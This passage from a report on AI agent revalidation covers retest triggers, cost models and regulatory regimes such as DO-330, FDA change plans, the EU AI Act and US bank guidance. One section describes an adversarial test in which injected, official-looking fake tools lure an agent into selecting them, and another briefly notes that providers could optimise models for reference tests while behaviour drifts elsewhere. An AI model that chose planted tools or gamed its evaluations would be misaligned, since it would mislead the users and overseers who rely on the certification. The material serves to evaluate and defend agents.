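The numbers are illustrative, and the categories depend heavily on them. When Burugupalli and colleagues used a narrower range of multipliers, three of their four example systems dropped a category. The score also does little to define what triggers revalidation. All four systems need it after "material changes" to much the same list of components, and the framework does not define how large a change must be to count as material.

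### A cheap screen before a full retest

When changes are frequent, a company can run a quick test after each one and save the full retest for changes that look important. Yeon, Chaudhary and Singh (2025) propose this in *Quantitative Certification of Agentic Tool Selection* for agents that choose among many tools. In their setup, a search program narrows a pool of 300 tools to the 10 that best match a request, and a language model selects one of those.

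The full test runs 1,000 trials. In each trial, another language model adds five misleading tools to the pool. After seeing which tool the agent chose, it replaces those five with new ones, for up to ten rounds. The agent passes a trial only if it chooses a suitable tool in every round. Llama 3.1 8B chose correctly 77% of the time with the original pool. When the added tools looked more authoritative than the real ones, the 95% upper confidence bound on its pass rate was 20%.

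These two figures are not directly comparable, since one is for a single choice and the other is for up to ten in a row. With only one round, the bound was 50%, which is still a large drop. An upper bound on the pass rate is useful only for refusing a certificate, but to grant one, a company would need a lower bound.

A full test required about 4,200 tool choices and took 3.5 hours on four powerful graphics processors. Yeon and colleagues therefore suggest a screen that runs only the search program, on a fixed set of requests, before and after each change to the pool. It measures two things:

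- The Jaccard distance between the old and new lists of 10 tools, which is 1 − (tools on both lists) / (tools on either list). If two of the 10 tools are replaced, the distance is 1 − 8/12 = 0.33.
- The share of requests for which a suitable tool has dropped off the list.

If the drift exceeds a threshold, the tester runs the full test. Yeon and colleagues do not give a threshold or report a trial of the screen. However, they found that adding 1,000 harmless tools to a pool of 300 lowered the bound only from 19% to 17% with authoritative-looking tools, and from 22% to 19% with near-copies of the right tool. These drops could be due to chance, and the bounds were already too low to fall much further. Still, the result suggests that growth in the pool alone may not require a full retest.

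The screen's main weakness is that it does not test which tool the language model chooses. In one trial, an agent that was supposed to book a meeting room chose a fake tool called "TimeBridge Pro [official]" in 9 of 10 rounds. If such a tool replaced one unimportant item on the list, the distance would be only 0.18 and the real booking tool would still be there. Even when Yeon and colleagues always kept a suitable tool on the list, the bound for ten rounds rose only to 43%. Editing the description of a tool already on the list might not change the distance at all.

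A tester could fix much of this by adding 100 one-round trials with the language model, which would take about four minutes at the speed of the full test. The tester should also compare each list with the one from the last full test. If every weekly update replaces one tool in 10, the distance between consecutive lists stays at 0.18, but after ten weeks the whole list could be new.

### How often to retest

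The best interval between calendar retests balances their cost against the cost of errors in the meantime. Suppose each retest costs C and leads to a repair that returns the error rate to its original level. Just after a retest, the extra errors cost nothing. A week later they cost g per week, after two weeks 2g, and so on. Over T weeks, they cost gT²/2 in total, so the average weekly cost of retests and extra errors is

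C/T + gT/2

This is lowest when its derivative, −C/T² + g/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2C/g)

Suppose a full retest of the invoice agent costs $20,000, the agent handles 200 invoices a week, each extra error costs $500, and the error rate rises by 0.3 percentage points a week. Then g = 200 × 0.003 × $500 = $300, and the best interval is √(40,000/300), or about 11.5 weeks.

| Interval | Retests, per week | Extra errors, per week | Total per week | Error rate before the retest |
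|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | $4,000 | $750 | $4,750 | 11.5% |
| 10 weeks | $2,000 | $1,500 | $3,500 | 13.0% |
| 11.5 weeks | $1,739 | $1,725 | $3,464 | 13.5% |
| 23 weeks | $870 | $3,450 | $4,320 | 16.9% |

The total changes little near the best interval, so a rough estimate of g is enough. If the error rate rose twice as fast, the best interval would be about 8 weeks.

A limit on permitted errors may require an earlier retest. The agent's error rate reaches the earlier example's limit of 13% after ten weeks, but the margin for chance and lag shortened its certificate to about five weeks. Retesting every five weeks costs 37% more than using the cheapest interval, but the company should do it because it has promised to stay below 13%.

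The formula covers only steady change. Suppose a new rule raises the error rate from 10% to 20% the day after a retest. The 20 extra errors a week would cost $10,000 a week, or $115,000 by the next retest 11.5 weeks later. If two such changes a year came at random times, the best calendar interval would fall to 7.6 weeks, and each change would still cost about $38,000 on average before the next retest. An event trigger could avoid most of this loss for the price of one retest, or less if a partial retest is enough.

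The assumption that retesting leads to repair is just as important. A retest that only produces a report costs $20,000 and prevents no errors. If each repair removes only half of the accumulated excess errors, the best interval falls to about 6.7 weeks, because each new period starts with some of the old errors. C should therefore include the cost of repair, and the company should decide in advance who will do it. If nobody can repair the agent, a retest is useful only if the company is willing to suspend the agent or restrict its work.

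### Who sets the triggers

The department that uses an agent usually knows the most about it, but even an honest department has a reason to set triggers loosely. Suppose the finance department pays for retests but bears only a quarter of the losses, and suppliers and other departments bear the rest. For the finance department, g is then $75 instead of $300, so its best interval is 23 weeks, by which time the error rate is close to 17%.

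In VITAL, the company running the clinical trial remains accountable for how it uses the agent and what risk it accepts, while its quality and governance staff approve the rules for revalidation. A similar division of responsibility would suit the invoice agent. Finance could propose the triggers, internal audit could approve them, and anyone who found a serious error could suspend the agent. Only internal audit could lift the suspension or loosen a trigger, and it would record the reason.

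Hsu and colleagues also expect firms and vendors to favor lenient classifications. Their remedies include judging an agent's autonomy by its logs and treating claims without evidence as if there were no Profile. The highest of their three assurance levels requires tests by an independent assessor, but they have not settled who would qualify. Fixed thresholds can also be gamed. Abraham and Bucknall warn that providers could optimize a model for the reference tests while its behavior drifts elsewhere. They add that changing the tests or keeping them secret would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

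Triggers can also be too sensitive. A full retest uses 1,000 fresh invoices, which is five weeks of the agent's work, so a company that ran one every week would soon have to reuse cases. Staff who see many false alarms may also start dismissing them without looking. Suppose the agent's tools change every week, and 4 of the 52 changes in a year are harmful. Retesting after every change would cost $1.04 million. A screen that catches 3 of the 4 harmful changes and flags 10% of the others would lead to about 8 full retests, costing $160,000. The fourth harmful change would go undetected until an audit or the next calendar retest.

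A retest that the agent passes may still have been warranted, for example because there was a new review threshold. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes changes that can require a reevaluation from those that actually alter what the agent may do. To find out whether its triggers are too sensitive, a company needs to know how often they react to changes that could not have mattered. Burugupalli and colleagues suggest testing this by making planned changes to a system and having assessors reclassify its risk without knowing which changes should matter.

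Strict triggers become expensive when many agents share a platform. Under Hsu and colleagues' scheme, a material change to the platform voids the Profile of every agent that relies on it. If a bank had 400 such agents and each retest cost $20,000, one update could cost $8 million. Hsu and colleagues therefore want platforms to track which agents depend on which component. If only 30 agents used the updated part, the cost would be $600,000. A company that still can't afford its retests would do better to narrow what its agents may do than to raise the trigger thresholds, because fewer changes would then affect the agents.

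## Recertification rules in aviation, medicine, banking and EU law

The Profile that Hsu and colleagues propose is voluntary, but regulators in several industries have long had to decide which changes reopen an approval. Their rules differ most on whether only changes to the product count, or also changes in its surroundings. This difference matters for agents because rewriting one of a company's rules can make an unchanged agent wrong.

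### Aviation: the user must show that nothing relevant has changed

Companies that write aircraft software use other software to build and check it. One tool might generate code from a design, and another might check that the tests have run every line. A company that wants to rely on a tool's output without checking it separately must first qualify the tool, which means showing that it works. The standard for this is DO-330. A qualification covers one version of the tool, used for stated requirements in a stated environment. Its rigor depends on how much harm the tool's errors could do.

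*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, drawing on work by Pothon and colleagues, describes three situations in which a company wants to reuse a qualified tool:

- If the tool, its requirements and its environment are all the same, the company can reuse the tool without requalifying it.
- If only the environment has changed, the company can reuse the tool if it shows that the new environment is equivalent and that the requirements still apply.
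- If the tool has changed, the company must requalify it, but an analysis of the change determines which of the old evidence is still valid.

The qualification lapses unless the company proves equivalence. A change matters if it affects how the tool's output supports the aircraft's certification, regardless of the change's size. Moving a tool to a faster computer may need only a short demonstration, whereas a small change in the format of its input files could make it report untested code as tested.

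DO-330 relies on controlling versions and conditions, and has no equivalent of a weekly audit to estimate an error rate. This suits tools that always give the same output for the same input, but language models don't always do so. European aviation regulators accept that their software standards don't fit machine learning well, because the link between a system's requirements and its behavior is only statistical. ED-324, the industry's first standard for AI in aviation, was due in December 2026.

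Proving equivalence would also take much more work for an agent. Suppose an agent made 100 errors in its original test of 1,000 cases, and its error rate is still 10% in a new environment. The company would need about 1,600 new cases to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that the rate has risen by less than 3 percentage points. For the invoice agent, that is eight weeks of work.

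### Medicine: approving changes before anyone makes them

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorizes a specific version of a medical device, and the manufacturer normally has to apply again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For software that its maker wants to retrain regularly, this could mean many applications. Congress therefore allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance of August 2025 for devices that use AI, recommends that a plan have three parts:

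- The description of modifications lists each change the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change, and what results the changed device must achieve.
- The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol reduces the risks.

In a January 2025 webinar on the previous version of the guidance, the FDA explained how a manufacturer should use an approved plan. The manufacturer first asks whether the plan lists the change, and then whether it made the change by the planned methods and achieved the required results. If both answers are yes, it can release the new version without another review, but it must document its analysis. If either answer is no, it must assess the change under the ordinary rules, which usually means a new application.

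A hypothetical program warns nurses when a patient's condition is getting worse. Its plan allows the manufacturer to retrain it twice a year on data from recent patients in adult wards, provided that the new version detects at least 90% of deteriorations in a fresh test without raising more false alarms. The plan covers a retrained version that detects 93% with fewer false alarms. It doesn't cover a version for adult wards that detects only 88%, because that misses the required result, or a version for children's wards, however well it performs, because the plan doesn't list that change.

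A plan applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorized with it. If the manufacturer makes a significant change outside the plan, it must submit the changed device and establish the plan again. Many devices reach the US market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a plan, the new device must be compared with the version from before any planned changes. This should keep a series of small changes from lowering the standard. Comparing an agent with its certified setup instead of last week's should have a similar effect.

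The manufacturer must show that each change is harmless, and it can choose not to have a plan. US manufacturers must also report deaths and serious injuries that their devices may have contributed to. These reports can reveal serious harm but are a poor way to detect a slow decline in accuracy.

A plan covers changes to the device. If a hospital starts admitting much sicker patients, the warning program may miss more of them, but the manufacturer has changed nothing, so neither of the FDA's two questions arises. A plan can make it easier to retrain the program for the new patients, but someone has to notice the problem first.

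### EU law: new assessments for changed systems, monitoring for the rest

The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who can get a loan. Checking invoices is not among these examples, so the duties would probably not apply to the invoice agent.

The provider of a high-risk system, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment showing that it meets the Act's requirements. For most of the listed uses, including hiring and credit, the provider does this itself, without an outside assessor. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

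CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) shows how hard it can be to apply this definition. (CERRE is a research center on regulation, and its members Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or commented on the series that includes the paper.) In its main example, a retailer buys a system that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then also uses it to choose employees for promotion and adds a feature that analyzes videos. These changes are probably a substantial modification. The answer is less clear if the retailer only lowers the score needed for the shortlist through the vendor's settings page, or if the vendor replaces the underlying language model with a newer version.

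Whoever makes a substantial modification becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. The retailer in the example could therefore become responsible for a new conformity assessment of software it had bought. According to general EU guidance on product rules, which CERRE cites, this assessment need not repeat tests that the change doesn't affect.

For systems that continue to learn while in use, the Act also does not treat a change as a substantial modification if the provider specified and documented it in the first assessment. The FDA takes a similar approach, but it reviews a manufacturer's plan before approving it. Under the Act, a provider that assesses its own system also decides whether its list of future changes is reasonable.

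The Commission has promised to clarify the definition of substantial modification. *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on this among those the Commission plans to publish. CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026, and they do not seem to have appeared by early December. CERRE suggests that they include lists of changes that do and don't count, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

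For anything that is not a substantial modification, the Act relies mainly on monitoring. The provider must collect and analyze data on the system's performance throughout its life, and the organization using the system must watch how it works and tell the provider about risks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, replaced the planned compulsory template for monitoring plans with a voluntary one, which the Commission must publish as part of guidance by 2 September 2027. Providers may need this guidance, since the experts at NIST's workshops most lacked trusted standards for monitoring.

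The duties for high-risk systems now apply from these dates:

| Systems | Date |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | When their design changes significantly |

The amendment postponed the first two dates. The original Act already had the 2030 deadline and the rule about significant changes. An older system here is one that was on the market or in use when the duties for its group began to apply.

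Monitoring has to be broad because a system can get worse even when nobody has changed it. CERRE gives the example of a hospital that uses one program to estimate each patient's risk before surgery and another to monitor the patient afterward. The second program sounds an alarm sooner if the first rated the patient as high-risk. The maker of the first program then recalibrates it on more recent patients, as its change plan allows, and it becomes more accurate for elderly people. But a "high-risk" rating now describes a different group of patients than the one for which the alarm program was tested, so the alarms may become less reliable and a patient could get help too late. Neither program has undergone a substantial modification, and both makers may have followed the rules.

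Certain users of high-risk systems must also assess how their use of the system could affect people's fundamental rights, and update the assessment if they consider that any of its elements has changed. This duty does take the system's surroundings into account, because those elements include the processes in which the organization uses it. The duty applies from 2 December 2027. The European Commission's *Commission seeks feedback on draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment*, published on 16 November 2026, invites comments on the form that these users will fill in. Updating the form could draw attention to a problem, but it doesn't test the system.

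### US banking: guidance that leaves agents out

US banks use statistical models for tasks such as estimating the chance that a borrower will default. Banks validate these models themselves, generally without a regulator approving each one in advance, and supervisors can examine how they do so. In April 2026, three US agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on this subject. The Federal Reserve calls the new version SR 26-2, and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced it in Bulletin 2026-13.

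The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) bulletin groups monitoring with validation. Its outline includes checking whether a model's design is sound and analyzing outcomes by comparing the model's estimates with what later happened. This comparison can detect a change in the model's environment even when the model itself hasn't changed. For example, if a recession makes more borrowers default than the model predicted, the comparison will show the difference.

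The 2011 guidance called for banks to review each model at least once a year, although the OCC said in 2025 that community banks did not have to validate their models annually. The new guidance is explicitly unenforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for failing to follow it, so it does not require a bank to retest a model after any particular change or period. The agencies expect it to be most useful to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

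It also excludes generative and agentic AI, which the OCC calls "novel and rapidly evolving". It therefore covers a bank's statistical credit model but not an agent that makes the same decision from the same loan application. The agencies said they would soon ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents.

Regulators have a reasonable case for waiting, because detailed rules for agents could soon be out of date and banks must still obey other laws on lending and safe operation. But the agents that change fastest probably need more monitoring than an old statistical model does. Until there is guidance for them, a bank could voluntarily monitor its agents as closely as its models.

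### One new approval policy under all four sets of rules

The lender in the earlier example, which lowers its limit for extensive checks from $80,000 to $50,000, might have bought an agent to assess consumers' loan applications. The agent would decide on loans up to the limit and pass larger ones to staff. If the lender rewrote its approval policy but nobody edited the agent's instructions, they would still give the limit as $80,000.

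The table applies each set of rules to this lender and its vendor, although only the EU rules would actually cover them, from December 2027.

| Rules | Retest required? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| DO-330 | Yes | The lender can't show that the agent's old requirements still apply |
| FDA | No | The vendor has made no change to assess |
| EU AI Act | No | The lender and vendor monitor the agent, and the lender updates its rights assessment |
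| US bank guidance | No | Nothing, because it excludes agents; for a statistical model, the matter would be left to the bank's monitoring |

Under DO-330, the result is the same whether or not a new policy counts as a change in the environment. One of the agent's requirements was to pass on applications above $80,000, which is no longer what the lender needs. The retest could be limited to the affected loans, since the rest of the policy is unchanged.

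The EU result would be different if the new policy changed the purpose for which the provider had assessed the agent. For example, the agent would probably need a new conformity assessment if the lender also began using it to price life insurance. A new dollar limit for the same kind of loan would probably not require one.

Monitoring alone could take a long time to detect the problem. Suppose a tenth of applications are for amounts between $50,000 and $80,000, and the agent used to make the wrong choice in 2% of cases, whatever the amount. Under the new policy it is wrong about nearly all of that tenth, so its overall error rate rises to 11.6%. If the lender permits a 5% error rate, the betting test described earlier would need about 110 checked applications to raise an alarm, which takes more than five weeks at 20 checks a week. If the lender permits 10%, the test would need about 2,700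 checks, or two and a half years. A retest on 20 past applications in the affected range would reveal the problem in a day.

DO-330's rules would not help if staff had informally started checking smaller loans extensively, because the lender would not know it had anything to prove. But a lender that rewrites its own policy knows about the change, so it has no good reason to wait for errors.

Correcting the agent can also attract more scrutiny than leaving it wrong. Applying the new policy means replacing $80,000 with $50,000 in the agent's instructions, which is a change to the product. Under the FDA's rules, the vendor would have to check whether its plan covered the edit and, if not, whether the edit needed a new application. Under the EU's rules, the lender would have to consider whether the edit was a substantial modification that made the lender the new provider. The edit probably isn't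 one, but without the Commission's guidelines a cautious lender might ask a lawyer first, while the agent kept approving loans under the old policy.

Looking up the current limit before each decision would avoid the edit, as in the invoice example at the beginning. DO-330's approach would still require evidence that the agent works correctly with a limit of $50,000. The other three would not require a retest.

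### Whether strict rules discourage useful updates

Requiring a new approval for every change is meant to prevent errors, but it also leads companies to make fewer changes, including ones that would fix errors. Suppose a full retest costs $20,000, as in the previous section, and an update would prevent errors that cost $1,500 a month. If the company plans to replace the agent in a year, the update would save only $18,000, so the company won't make it and the errors will continue.

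The EU's treatment of older systems creates a similar incentive. A credit system on the market before 2 December 2027 can stay outside the high-risk rules as long as its design doesn't change significantly. This spares companies from reworking existing systems, but it also rewards them for leaving those systems alone while their customers and policies change, because a significant improvement would subject the whole system to the Act. The EU sets a compliance deadline for older systems used by public authorities, but not for those used by private lenders.

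It is hard to tell how many useful updates such rules prevent. When the FDA asked for comments on its draft guidance, some respondents wanted it to let plans cover more types of change. This shows demand for easier updates, but manufacturers would want them whether or not the existing rules were harming patients.

The best response is to approve changes in advance. The company and the approver agree on a plan that sets the test method and the pass mark, and the company then tests each update under that plan. If the plan costs $30,000 once and each update costs $3,000 to test, four updates like the one above would cost $42,000 in total and save $72,000.

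A plan works well only for changes that someone can foresee. The lender can't know its future policies, but it can expect the limit for extensive checks to move. It could test the agent in advance with limits from $30,000 to $100,000. If the limit then changed to $50,000, experts would mark the correct action for 100 past applications between $50,000 and $80,000. If the agent got all 100 right, its error rate on such loans would probably be below 3%, and it could stay in use. A policy that also required a guarantor for some loans would be outside the plan and need a larger retest.

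Plans can also be too broad. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the scope of their first assessment, which affects how often the system must be reassessed. A provider that assesses itself has an incentive to describe future changes vaguely enough to cover almost anything. The FDA can refuse a plan that is too broad, which makes its approach safer but takes more of the regulator's time.

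Advance approval also doesn't cover changes that leave the agent itself unchanged. A plan that lists only updates to the agent would not have required a new test when the lender rewrote its policy. To require one, the certificate needs a rule like DO-330's, under which it lapses when the policy changes unless someone shows that the old test still applies. Applying such a rule to every change in the agent's surroundings would be too strict, because proving equivalence for an agent can take eight weeks of new cases. Limiting it to written policies that the agent has to follow would require much less work, because the lender knows when these change and can test only the decisions they affect.
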